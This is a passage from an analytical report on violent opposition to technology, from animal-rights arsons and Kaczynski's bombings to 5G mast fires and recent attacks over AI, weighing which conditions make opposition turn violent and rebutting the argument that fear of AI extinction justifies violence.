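Luck played some part in the absence of deaths. In 2006 activists in Los Angeles left a firebomb outside an elderly woman's home, which they had mistaken for that of her neighbor, a primate researcher, but it failed to go off. If each of the 239 arsons and bombings had carried a 1-in-80 chance of killing somebody, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no deaths at all. At that level of risk, another 239 attacks would kill three people on average. The record rules out a much higher risk than this, but it doesn't show that the attacks were safe.

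Restraint and the choice of targets therefore probably explain most of the low toll, and luck may explain why it was close to zero rather than a handful of deaths. This is a reason not to apply the same death rate to attacks over AI. Two of the five attacks in the strict count were on people's homes, and neither attacker is known to have belonged to a movement with rules against hurting people.

### The laws that followed

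Britain responded directly to SHAC's pressure on suppliers in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. The Act made it an offense to harm an animal research organization by committing or threatening crimes or certain civil wrongs, such as trespass, to make another business break off its contracts. It also outlawed intimidating people connected with such an organization. Each offense carried a maximum sentence of five years. People could still try to persuade suppliers peacefully.

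The effect of the new offenses is unclear. In 2009 a court sentenced SHAC's leaders to up to 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, which had been a crime long before 2005. Understanding Animal Research attributed a considerable drop in British extremism to the imprisonment of leaders.

In the United States, the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 had already increased the penalties for damaging businesses that use animals. In March 2006 prosecutors used it to convict SHAC's American branch and six activists. Congress still passed the broader Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act that November, which also protects companies that do business with an animal enterprise. The American Civil Liberties Union had warned that the bill was vague and could criminalize demonstrations and boycotts. The final text exempts peaceful picketing and other speech that the Constitution protects.

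The word "terrorism" remained controversial. Prosecutors charged two activists under the Act for releasing mink from an Illinois fur farm in 2013, an act of sabotage that hurt nobody. According to Fletcher Security Review, the two argued that labeling them terrorists denied them due process, and they lost their appeal in 2017.

Carson tested whether American laws had deterred attacks and got different results from two methods. In monthly counts, attacks rose by about 3 percent after the 1992 law and did not change significantly after the 2006 one. When she modeled the time between attacks, allowing for how recent attacks had gone, the 2006 law appeared to cut the risk of another attack by 45 percent.

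The second result is weaker than it looks, because Carson's data stop in 2007, about a year after the law passed, and attacks had been falling since a peak of 159 in 2001. Arsons and bombings dropped sharply in 2006, but the Act did not pass until November. A better explanation for that drop is that in December 2005 federal agents began arresting members of the "Family," a cell responsible for more than 20 of the attacks that Chermak and colleagues counted. Arrests can reduce attacks more than a new law does when a few people commit so many of them.

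### Researchers who left or hid their work

Some researchers gave up their work. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, stopped experimenting on primates after activists harassed his family, and told them, "You win." Atkinson's team at Leeds had to abandon a trial of GM potatoes after vandals destroyed about 400 plants (*Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat*, 2008). The threat of trouble also stopped some projects before they began. Cambridge University dropped plans for a primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of security, and *The history of GM crops in Italy* reports that fear of protest blocked field trials in the Netherlands.

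Others found ways to continue. Switzerland set up a protected site for GM field research, which *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (2013) presents as a model for other European countries. A 2012 wheat trial went ahead despite campaigners' threats to "decontaminate" it, which a scientist at Rothamsted, an English agricultural institute, recalls as disturbing in *How to eat an idea*. Vandalism continues in Italy, where researchers planted 200 seedlings of a disease-resistant risotto rice in May 2024 and vandals destroyed them by June, according to Ökoprog's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*.

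Many British institutions that used animals avoided talking about it. In 2014 dozens of them signed an agreement to be more open, which suggests they thought secrecy had become a problem in itself. An institution that hides its research from activists also makes it harder for everyone else to judge whether the work is justified.

These cases don't show how many researchers left, or whether sabotage was the main reason. The writer in GEN blames "hoodlums" for a German university's decision to stop research on GM crops, but the university official he quotes blamed opposition from politicians and the public. It would be even harder to count the students who chose another field after seeing all this.

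## Lone attackers and small cells

The Animal Liberation Front at least had guidelines against killing, and supporters who could object when someone broke them. Other people, acting alone or in small cells, attacked technology without the support of a mass movement. The best known is Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber.

### Kaczynski's bombs

Kaczynski was a Harvard-trained mathematician who taught at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his 16 bomb attacks killed three people and injured 23. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) gives 24 injured.

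Ted Kaczynski's bombs killed nobody for the first seven years. In December 1985 one killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento. After a witness saw him in 1987, Kaczynski stopped for six years. He killed two more people near the end of his campaign, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, in December 1994 and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist, in April 1995. Someone estimating the danger in 1984 would have found no deaths, and in 1992 the campaign probably looked finished. The death toll could also have been far higher. In 1979 one of his bombs filled an airliner with smoke, but the pilots landed safely.

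In court, neither side treated Kaczynski as a political actor. A defense psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with schizophrenia, while prosecutors described a murderer who wanted revenge. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, examined his journals and letters and found little evidence of psychosis. He did want revenge, but his motive was also political. In 1971 he wrote that he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment." Fleming thinks his psychology may explain why he became violent, while his ideas explain why he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he personally disliked. That seems right about the kind of victim he chose, but it explains less about his choice of individuals, whom he picked at random from library research, according to the FBI.

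### Why he thought reform was impossible

In his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski starts from the claim that people need goals that take effort and need to reach some of them, which he called the "power process." He argued that finding food and shelter once met this need, but industrial society has made survival easy for most people in rich countries. They turn instead to "surrogate activities" such as sports, research or activism, which he thought left them feeling empty.

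Kaczynski gave two reasons for rejecting attempts to reform technology. First, he argued that the parts of the system depend on one another, so nobody can keep the good parts and throw out the bad. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, electronics and a rich economy to pay for it. Second, he argued that technology takes away freedom in steps that each look worthwhile. Cars at first gave people an extra way to travel, but cities then spread out until many residents had to drive. He expected people to hand over decisions to intelligent machines in a similar way, one after another, until they could no longer manage without them. He concluded that reform would always fail in the end and that the whole system had to collapse.

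The first reply is weaker, because Denmark rejected nuclear power and still kept its hospitals. Kaczynski could have answered that Denmark built other power stations instead, but by that reasoning any restriction that worked would count as too small to matter, which would make his claim very hard to test. The point about cars is stronger, and many peaceful people make the same point about smartphones.

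Neither reply explains how killing the owner of a computer store would bring down industrial society. Kaczynski wrote in 1971 that he did not expect to accomplish anything.

### How his brother recognized him

The FBI began leading a task force on the bombings in 1979, and it eventually grew to more than 150 full-time staff. They examined every bomb fragment and studied the victims' lives, but neither effort identified him.

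In 1995 Theodore Kaczynski sent newspapers his manifesto and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. The FBI recommended publication in the hope that a reader would recognize the author. The Washington Post and The New York Times published it that September, and thousands of people suggested suspects. David Kaczynski suggested his brother, Theodore, and supplied letters Theodore had written. Analysts matched the writing to the manifesto, and agents arrested Theodore on April 3, 1996. They found a live bomb, ready to mail, in his cabin. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

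Ted Kaczynski evaded a very large investigation for 17 years, and he might have continued to do so if he hadn't sought to publish his manifesto. An attacker who publishes nothing could be even harder to find.

### Four small groups

CLODO, whose French name means roughly "committee for liquidating or subverting computers," attacked computer companies and a government computer center, mostly around Toulouse, from 1980 to 1983. Its members said they worked in computing, and they objected to the use of computers to keep files on people and control them. Sources list about six to ten attacks. The attacks injured nobody and stopped without the police ever identifying a member. France was then starting to put terminals for Minitel, an early online service, into millions of homes.

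Individualists Tending Toward the Wild, known by its Spanish initials ITS, appeared in Mexico in 2011. Its first bomb seriously injured a university employee that April, and another injured two academics at the Monterrey Institute of Technology a few months later. ITS initially took Kaczynski as its main inspiration and targeted scientists, especially in nanotechnology. *On the margins of terrorist propaganda* (Torres-Soriano, 2026) recounts that Kaczynski wrote to the group in 2012 to reject its "naive" idea of revolution.

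ITS soon dropped the idea of revolution. Its statements came to celebrate killing anyone who lived in modern society, and in 2017 a package bomb outside a Mexico City church badly injured a man who picked it up. Many anarchists publicly disowned the group, and others had already come to doubt its claims. It signed statements with the names of many supposed cells, and in 2019 it claimed to be active in eight countries, but nobody has found an organization connecting them.

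Lubrano counts 48 attacks claimed by ITS and credits the group with killing a nanotechnology scientist in 2011. Torres-Soriano reports that police blamed common criminals for the killing of a university researcher, which ITS claimed in November of that year. This is a good reason not to count the 2011 death as an ITS killing. The Mexican authorities also rejected the group's later claims to have murdered people connected with universities, and they accept only a few of its attacks as genuine. ITS claimed fewer attacks from 2018 but continued its propaganda.

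In May 2012 two Italian anarchists, Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai, shot Roberto Adinolfi in the leg in Genoa. Adinolfi ran the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare. The attackers acted in the name of the Informal Anarchist Federation, a name other anarchists had used since 2003 when sending parcel bombs. Police arrested both men that September, and a court later sentenced each to more than nine years. Italy had little nuclear development left for them to stop, since voters had rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011.

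Germany's Vulkangruppe, or "volcano group," began in 2011 with an attack on railway cables in Berlin. The attackers named themselves after Eyjafjallajökull, the Icelandic volcano whose ash had grounded flights across Europe the year before. Early statements were about nuclear power and war, while later ones were about digital networks, Tesla and, most recently, AI data centers. Other cells have used the names of other volcanoes, so several groups that never met may have carried out the attacks Lubrano attributes to the network.

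### How often they attacked and how many died

The yearly rates below run from the first attack to the last. For ITS, they cover the decade in which it published claims.

| Campaign | Active | Attacks | Attacks per year | Deaths | How it ended | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Kaczynski | 1978–1995 | 16 | 0.9 | 3 | Arrest after his brother's tip | None known |
| CLODO | 1980–1983 | About 6–10 | About 2 | 0 | Stopped; no arrests | Local damage; no known slowdown in computing |
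| ITS | 2011–2020 | 48 claimed; few confirmed | Up to 4.8 | 0 confirmed | Declined from 2018 | No known slowdown in nanotechnology |
| Adinolfi's attackers | May 2012 | 1 | Too few for a rate | 0 | Arrests within months | None known |
| Vulkangruppe | Since 2011 | At least 13 | 0.9 | None reported | No known end | Several days' lost production at Tesla; power cuts |

If every ITS claim were true, these campaigns would total about 86 attacks and three deaths, or one death for every 29 attacks. If only a handful were true, the death rate per attack would roughly double without any more deaths, so the overall average is a poor guide. Kaczynski killed one person for every five or so bombs, while the others have no confirmed killing in roughly 70 claimed attacks.

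How deadly environmentalists appear also depends on whether Kaczynski is counted among them. Fleming cites a dataset of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010, of which four were fatal attacks, three of them Kaczynski's. But Fleming found that almost none of Kaczynski's ideas came from environmentalists. Kaczynski accepted that a rational plan might someday solve environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the system that carried it out. Moving him into a separate class of anti-technology attackers makes environmentalists look even less deadly and makes the new, much smaller class look very dangerous, mostly because of his attacks.

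The table also leaves out people who gave up after one failed attempt or whom police stopped early, so it probably overstates how long a typical campaign lasts. These rates apply only to campaigns already under way, so any forecast also needs a separate estimate of the chance that a new one starts.

### The 5G fires of 2020

In spring 2020 a false rumor circulated that 5G mobile networks caused or spread Covid-19. People in Britain began setting fire to phone masts in early April. By early May the industry group Mobile UK had counted 77 attacks, nearly as many as the five campaigns in the table claimed in almost five decades. Other people abused telecom engineers in the street. Arsonists also attacked masts in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe.

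No British organization was behind the wave. Many of the damaged masts did not carry 5G, which suggests the attackers knew little about their targets. Lubrano discusses attacks on 5G networks as part of the far right's interest in anti-technology violence. Some attacks in other countries may fit that description, but in Britain the rumor alone seems to have been enough to motivate the attackers.

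*Pylons Ablaze* (Jolley and Paterson, 2020) surveyed 601 people in Britain about the 5G rumor. Those who believed it more strongly tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to think violence over 5G was justified and to say they might take part in something similar. The link was strongest among the most paranoid respondents. Because people answered only once, the survey can't show that the rumor made them angry or that anger made them approve of violence. Angry people may find such rumors easier to believe. The survey also measured only what people said they might do.

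The fires became much less common that summer. Arrests, the removal of posts by social media companies and the end of the first lockdown may all have helped, but their effects are hard to separate. Phone companies kept building 5G networks. The British government slowed that work more than the fires did when, in July 2020, it ordered the companies on security grounds to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Ministers expected a delay of two to three years.

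Short bursts of attacks are worth watching for, as well as long campaigns. A rumor can set off dozens of attacks before analysts have identified a group to study, and a yearly average would almost completely hide such a burst.

### Kaczynski's readers today

Kaczynski's ideas have spread well beyond people who share his goals, and his admirers usually adopt only the parts they like. In a study that UnHerd quotes, Fleming calls him "a magnet for radicals of different stripes" because he is hard to categorize.

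Anarchists have adopted Kaczynski's view of technology as a single system. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025) describes *325*, an anarchist zine whose earlier issues presented its struggle as the one Kaczynski began in 1978. The zine reappeared in 2025, more than four years after Dutch police seized its server. Its new issue recommends 3D-printed guns, which seems inconsistent with its opposition to technology. Lubrano explains this partly by noting that some anti-technology anarchists use Kaczynski's distinction between small-scale technology, which a few people can run unaided, and large-scale technology, which needs an industrial society. The guns would then count as small-scale, but that reasoning would be poor because manufacturing the printer still requires industry.

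Kaczynski called himself an anarchist in his letters to newspapers but later described this as "a big, big mistake." According to Fleming, Kaczynski broke with the green anarchists because they were also concerned with racism, sexism and animal rights, which he considered distractions from destroying technology.

In a 2020 essay, Ted Kaczynski also condemned eco-fascists for their fixation on race, and he wanted the anti-technology movement to encourage racial and cultural mixing. Eco-fascists admire him anyway, and Lawfare describes how white supremacists read race into passages that don't mention it, such as his complaint that technological society weakens families and local communities. ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, therefore advises analysts to look for eco-extremism on the far right as well as among radical environmentalists.

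Many more people encounter him through jokes. Diggit Magazine's *From Manifesto to Myth* describes a meme that puts his mugshot over news of Russian companies testing satellites to show advertisements in the night sky. Someone can share it because they hate advertising, without having read the manifesto or approving of the bombs. Similarly, following the Instagram account allegedly run by the man arrested in Rome doesn't prove that someone has read the manifesto or approves of the bombs.

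In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Abrams distinguishes extremists who ultimately want to destroy technology, or a particular technology such as AI, from those who add complaints about technology to another cause. She argues that social media content may draw people toward either kind of violence. She also cites a study that links fear of technology to support for political violence among American adults. Like the 5G survey, that study measures what people approve of.

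Abrams's account of the San Diego mosque attack of May 2026, *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters*, shows how hard it can be to tell her two groups apart. Two teenagers killed three people and then themselves. Abrams finds neo-Nazism, misogyny and nihilism in their manifesto, along with a strong fear of technology that she thinks other analysts have neglected. She says an anti-technology ideology helped drive them. But bigotry explains their choice of a mosque much better than anything they had taken from Kaczynski.

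## What turns opposition violent

Most people who share an attacker's complaint never hurt anybody, so the complaint alone can't explain the attack. Researchers who study protest and terrorism have proposed conditions that make violence more likely, such as a heavy loss that falls on one group, a lack of lawful ways to complain, or the example of earlier attacks. Because such conditions are easy to find after an attack, a fairer test also includes cases where the condition was present but no violence followed, and attacks that happened without it.

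### Concentrated losses

When several million people each lose a little, nobody has much reason to risk prison. Violence is more likely when one trade or village loses a lot, because the people there know each other and often agree on whom to blame. The Swing riots are good evidence for this, since threshing machines caused more unrest in the parishes that had them.

But farmers in some parts of England used the machines for decades without any recorded collective opposition. Many people who attacked technology had lost little or nothing to it. The arsonists who burned British phone masts in 2020 believed a rumor, and the Animal Liberation Front acted on behalf of laboratory animals.

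Feeling wronged may matter more than being poor. *Who Supports Political Violence?* (Armaly and Enders, 2024) found that perceived victimhood was among the strongest predictors of support for violence, along with authoritarianism, populism and white identity. *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* (Maese and Ritter) reports a Gallup survey of more than 20,000 American adults in the summer of 2025. Sixteen percent said it was sometimes OK to use violence for a political goal, and rich and poor respondents gave similar answers. Hardship does seem to matter in some places. *Radicalization in Context* (Hruschka) used data from more than 50 countries and found that people in material hardship were more likely to justify terrorism, though the patterns varied by country.

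The loss people expect from AI is large but spread out. Northeastern Global News cites a Pew survey in which 71 percent of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. A loss expected sometime in the next 20 years, in no particular occupation, is a weak form of this condition. People who live near data centers come closer to the strong form because the noise and the bills are local and residents can identify the councilor who voted for the project.

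### Closed channels

People who think a lawful complaint might succeed have something to lose by breaking the law. If they decide that nobody in power will ever listen, violence may look like the only option left. Kitschelt's theory about nuclear protest is based on a similar idea.

*Fueling the fire* (Turner, Reinhart and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the link between anger about the 2024 US presidential election and support for violence depended on feeling ignored by the government. The study surveyed 1,713 adults between five weeks before the vote and three weeks after it. Respondents rated their anger from 0 to 100 and said whether people like them had any say in government and whether officials cared what they thought. Among people who felt ignored, angrier respondents showed more support for violence and for undemocratic acts such as refusing to accept an election result. Among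 people who thought the government listened, extremely angry respondents showed no more support than calm ones, and moderately angry respondents showed only slightly more.

The study has limits. Dolan (2026), in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored*, quotes Turner as saying that tolerance for violence was "very low" overall, so even the angry people who felt ignored mostly opposed it. The questions about partisan violence also covered online harassment and threatening messages, which are far less severe than a firebombing. And because each person answered only once, it is unclear whether feeling ignored came before support for violence. Someone who already approves of violence may be quicker to conclude that officials don't care.

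Exclusion doesn't affect everyone the same way. In a survey in four European countries, people who felt that society shut out their group were more supportive of political violence, but their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken that link (Hedrih, 2026, *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions*).

The earlier cases fit the theory only loosely. Nottingham's knitters broke frames while lobbying for a bill, and the Swing riots spread more easily to parishes with a habit of petitioning. In Indianapolis, opponents of data centers were preparing to challenge councilors at the next election when someone shot at Ron Gibson's house. Electoral opposition was still possible, though the shooter may not have thought so.

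Whether political channels are closed to opponents of AI depends on what they want. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* reports that some of the largest technology companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying over nine months and have nearly doubled such spending since 2020. Someone who wants strict national rules could reasonably feel outspent. Local opponents of data centers have done much better. Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents helped block or delay in spring 2025 alone. Campaigners who want a worldwide halt have the hardest task, because no council or court can grant it.

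### Organizations that can bargain

Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies at Sam Houston State University, argues in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that organization usually prevents violence, "at least at first." An organized group can negotiate, lobby, sue and vote as a bloc, and its leaders have a stake in keeping the fight legal. He cites New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, who face competition from robotaxis. By his account, they made no attacks, and their 28,000-member union kept up the pressure until the state withdrew a robotaxi proposal and the city let a testing permit lapse.

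The drivers had a channel that worked, but this doesn't show that their union prevented violence. They won before robotaxis had taken much of their work, so they had less reason to be furious than the Yorkshire croppers. A better comparison would be drivers without a union in a city where robotaxis already compete for passengers, such as San Francisco. Nothing in the record suggests that the people who burned a Waymo there in 2024 were drivers.

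Organized groups have also turned violent. In June 2015, French taxi unions called a national strike against a cheap Uber service, and some drivers overturned cars and burned tires. Uber suspended the service about a week later. The Basque separatist group ETA murdered people, though it was far better organized than the farmers who opposed the nuclear plant at Wyhl. The animal-rights campaign SHAC had a strategy, a staff and a list of targets.

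Lundberg's argument works better if "organization" means a body that can win something lawfully for its members and would lose it by breaking the law. A union with a contract fits that description, but ETA does not. He recognizes the difference, since he warns that a movement can later capture scattered grievances and turn them against the whole system. His example is the late 19th-century anarchists, who by his count assassinated six heads of state.

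His argument does not fit new graduates well. He says white-collar workers and recent graduates who are losing entry-level jobs to AI have almost no organizations, which keeps them quiet for now. They boo AI's promoters at graduation ceremonies, but the lack of a union has not made them violent, and it may make collective action of any kind harder.

Campaigners on extinction risk have organizations but little bargaining power, because they can't withhold labor that AI companies need. Their groups can still restrain members, as Stop AI tried to do when it expelled the man at the center of the November 2025 alert. The Lowy Institute says such groups reflect "genuine public concern, not extremism." If the groups collapsed, fewer people would be around to notice a change in their most desperate members.

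### Harsh policing

The sociologist Donatella della Porta, who studied political violence in Italy and West Germany, argues that policing plays a large role in escalation. When police beat or arrest peaceful demonstrators along with violent ones, moderates have less reason to trust the state and more to sympathize with militants. A death can also move a small group to seek revenge, as the deaths at Rawfolds may have moved the croppers who shot William Horsfall.

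Force does not always make opposition violent. When police cleared the protest at Wyhl, a larger crowd gathered but there was no political violence, and arrests during the Swing riots calmed the parishes where they were made. Many French protesters seem to have become discouraged after Vital Michalon's death at Creys-Malville, although a rocket attack came later.

Whether opposition turns violent probably depends most on whom the police arrest. The arrests of the "Family" removed a few prolific arsonists, whereas arresting everybody at an environmental meeting would have caught few of them and angered many other people.

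Policing of AI protests has so far been petty more often than brutal. Most of the people arrested at American data center protests were peaceful, and many of those arrested in Amsterdam may only have trespassed. But police are not known to have killed anyone protesting against AI, whereas a police grenade killed a protester at the Creys-Malville nuclear site in France in 1977.

### Rivalry in a shrinking movement

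Della Porta and the political scientist Sidney Tarrow studied Italian protest between 1966 and 1973. Violence was present from the start, but its share of protest grew as the big demonstrations faded, and small groups carried out more of it. They attributed this partly to competition for a shrinking pool of activists, in which a group could stand out by being more militant than its rivals. Koopmans found a similar pattern in West Germany.

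A shrinking movement doesn't always give way to a more violent one. French opponents of nuclear power largely gave up in the early 1980s, and no armed campaign took their place. The animal-rights campaign SHAC closed down, and no successor is known to have killed anyone.

Opposition to AI shows no clear sign of shrinking, so this condition doesn't yet apply. Activists show early hints of competing for attention, such as Michael Trazzi's hunger strike, but a hunger strike is a peaceful way to outdo a short demonstration.

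### Imitation

A potential attacker can learn from an earlier attack that such attacks are possible, whom others blame, and how much publicity to expect. The British phone mast fires of 2020 probably spread partly in this way, as did the Swing riots.

In a more recent case, federal prosecutors allege that in April 2026 a worker at a warehouse in Ontario, California, complained on video about pay while setting a fire there that caused an estimated $500 million in damage. They say he had compared himself to the killer of Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive shot dead in New York in December 2024. The case has nothing to do with AI, but if the allegation is true, it shows a killing in one industry inspiring arson in another.

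However, most notorious attacks don't start a wave. Kaczynski has had admirers for three decades but few proven imitators, and nobody is known to have copied the rocket attack on Superphénix. Attacks that happen close together may also have a common cause, such as a news story that angered two strangers. The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing in San Francisco happened close together, but there is no public evidence that the second attacker copied the first.

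### When nobody seems responsible

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, argued in 2026 that AI adds a new difficulty, which he calls the accountability gap. Suppose an automated system denies someone's benefits claim. The engineers designed it months earlier and knew nothing about the claimant. A manager bought it, and an official followed its output. Each can blame someone else, so no particular person seems to have decided on the serious harm the claimant suffered.

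Veilleux-Lepage expects the anger to shift to people and buildings that represent the system, such as executives, researchers, local officials who approve data centers, and the data centers themselves. The accountability gap differs from what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," in which people blame a human operator who had little control over the machine, because the gap involves no such operator.

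Researchers have long thought that an identifiable culprit helps turn discontent into action, as Veilleux-Lepage himself notes. If so, a harm without a culprit should produce less violence, unless people reliably find a substitute. They might instead blame bad luck or give up. Unless Veilleux-Lepage's theory predicts which of these will happen, it will fit almost any outcome.

Neither April attack clearly involved a stand-in target. Gibson, whose house was shot at, had supported the data center, and Altman runs the kind of company that the accused allegedly feared. Better evidence would be a case in which someone harmed by an automated decision attacked a person who had no part in it, but no such case is known among AI attacks. Lubrano, writing for GNET, offers a simpler explanation for why anti-technology extremists focus on AI, calling it a "powerful symbol of the technological system."

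### Change that outruns institutions

Veilleux-Lepage's other addition is the "tempo problem." Societies usually absorb disruptive technologies through courts, regulators, unions and retraining programs, which take years or decades to adapt. AI is spreading much faster. He contrasts household electricity, which took several decades to become nearly universal in the United States, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within months. People harmed by AI in the meantime may find no remedy yet and conclude that none is coming.

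Executives can make violent opposition more likely by how they describe AI. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in July 2025 that some categories of jobs could be "totally, totally gone." *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the concern that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. People who believe that nothing can stop a technology have little reason to oppose it through peaceful means such as public hearings.

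The speed of adoption is a poor measure of the speed of harm, though, since most of those 100 million people chose to use ChatGPT. Slow change has also led to violence. The first recorded threats over threshing machines came nearly 40 years before the Swing riots, which should have given Parliament enough time to respond. How long people go without help may matter more than how quickly the machines arrive.

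Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that his framework is theoretical and that he has not tested it against a representative set of cases. He does not claim to predict when or how often violence will occur. He also raises the most obvious objection, which is that hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on a grievance about AI. He replies that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it limits the theory's usefulness. If 100 million people had a grievance and 100 of them attacked somebody, the rate would be one in a million, and knowing that someone had a grievance would be almost no help in identifying likely attackers.

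### Why approval of violence predicts so little

A 2026 survey study in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, which Abrams cites for GNET, reports "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. That association can still be small, because "robust" usually means that a result holds up when researchers change the analysis. The association also doesn't show that fear comes first. Feeling like a victim may lead people both to fear technology and to approve of violence.

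Far more people approve of political violence than are willing to commit it. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, Pear analyzed a 2022 survey of 8,620 American adults by researchers at the University of California, Davis. Roughly a quarter of Democrats and between 35 and 50 percent of Republicans thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political objectives. Fewer than 3 percent of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone themselves, and the parties did not differ significantly in that willingness.

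Even stated willingness greatly overpredicts violence. One percent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, many times the number who carry out political attacks in a year. Careless answers account for some of the excess. If one respondent in a hundred picked the most extreme option by mistake or as a joke, a survey of this size would wrongly count about 86 people as willing to commit violence.

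Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. Maese and Ritter caution that people who say violence is "sometimes OK" often don't have the worst cases in mind, and that far fewer accept assault or murder when a survey names them. But in an Emerson College poll a week after Thompson's death, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 called his killing at least somewhat acceptable. No wave of executive killings followed in 2025, so approval on that scale does not lead directly to action.

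The people who approve of violence may also differ from those who commit it. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalyzes studies from 1995 to 2025, found the most support among young adults and little evidence that support depends on gender, in contrast to research on who commits violence. Among lonely people under 30, however, Gallup found that 45 percent of men and 25 percent of women said violence was sometimes OK. That gap is still much smaller than the one among attackers, nearly all of whom are men.

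Trends in approval of political violence are no better a guide to how much of it occurs. Maese and Ritter note that about 15 percent of Americans accepted political violence in Gallup surveys in 1970, 1995 and 2025, although the questions differed somewhat. Yet American radicals set off far more bombs in 1970 than in 2025.

Attacks on AI rose in 2026 by every count, even as support for political violence fell. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reports that both support for violence and willingness to commit it fell across the ideological spectrum before the midterm elections, although supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement remained the most likely to justify it. Garen Wintemute, who directs the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, said that "entrapment in a spiral of escalating political violence is not inevitable." The attacks on AI were so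 few that a handful of people could have produced the whole increase while millions of others became more peaceful.

### Indicators to watch

Tracking the conditions directly is more useful. The indicators below describe situations rather than individuals, and none of them is a reason to monitor someone who criticizes AI. They overlap, since harsh policing and slow institutions can both make peaceful channels for opposition look closed. Adding them into a single score would therefore count the same problem several times.

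| Condition | What to track | State for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated loss | Job losses in one occupation or town within a year or two; local bills and noise | Wide fear of job loss; concentrated costs mostly near data centers |
| Closed channels | How many people think officials ignore them; how often opponents win votes, lawsuits and hearings | Often open locally; weaker nationally; nearly closed for a global halt |
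| No organization that can bargain | Membership, recognized negotiating partners and recent agreements | Unions for some drivers and writers; almost none for new graduates |
| Harsh or indiscriminate policing | Arrests of peaceful protesters; injuries and deaths | Many petty arrests; no known deaths |
| Rivalry in a shrinking movement | Falling turnout alongside new splinter groups | No clear sign of shrinking |
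| Imitation | Attackers who cite earlier attacks; unusual clusters | A cluster in April, with no proven link |
| Accountability gap | Automated decisions that nobody can appeal to a named person; attacks on people with no part in the harm | Plausible, but no clear case |
| Change that outruns institutions | Time between a new kind of harm and the first lawful remedy | Fast adoption; little direct measurement of the delay |

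## Whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

Most of these conditions could arise with any unpopular technology. AI is unusual because many of the people who know it best warn that it could kill everyone. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, some critics said that anyone who sincerely believed those warnings ought, logically, to be violent. Others said that the warnings push some people into violence. Either claim could be true without the other, since people can act on a bad argument.

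### An argument for violence

People who fear extinction from AI often hear that their peacefulness proves the fear is insincere. *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects examples of such taunts. In one, someone asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch why she didn't bomb a data center if stopping AI was so important.

The reasoning behind the taunts has four premises:

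- Advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction.
- An attack would make extinction less likely.
- Nothing lawful would work as well.
- Preventing extinction would justify the attack.

The argument for violence depends on all of its premises, so someone can think extinction is likely and still reject violence. Many AI researchers consider extinction unlikely, and if they are right, the argument fails. A harder test is to grant the risk and see whether the other premises hold.

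Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is right that the danger of AI doesn't depend on what frightened people might do about it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he mocks the reasoning of a few critics, who say warnings of extinction must be false because believing them could justify violence.

### Whether an attack would lower the risk

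Yudkowsky's main reply is that stopping any one person or company would not prevent extinction. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, he would lose his job and somebody else would carry on. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips instead. Stopping one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little.

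This may undervalue delay, which could give governments time to agree on rules. A reader of the essay also suggested that an attacker might hope to scare other executives into stopping. Threats have made individuals quit, as when Dario Ringach gave up his experiments on primates. But primate research continued without him, and AI companies have far more money for guards and replacements.

An attack could also make extinction more likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives 18 arguments against violence, most of them about how it would backfire. China's government might refuse to deal with any movement linked to attacks, and a treaty without China would achieve little. Companies could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, and might treat their own worried employees as threats. These are predictions, and the essay's author admitted leaving out the best case for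 the other side for fear of being quoted out of context. The attack on Altman's home has already begun to damage the movement's reputation. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the technology investor Garry Tan called it "the predictable endpoint of an ideology."

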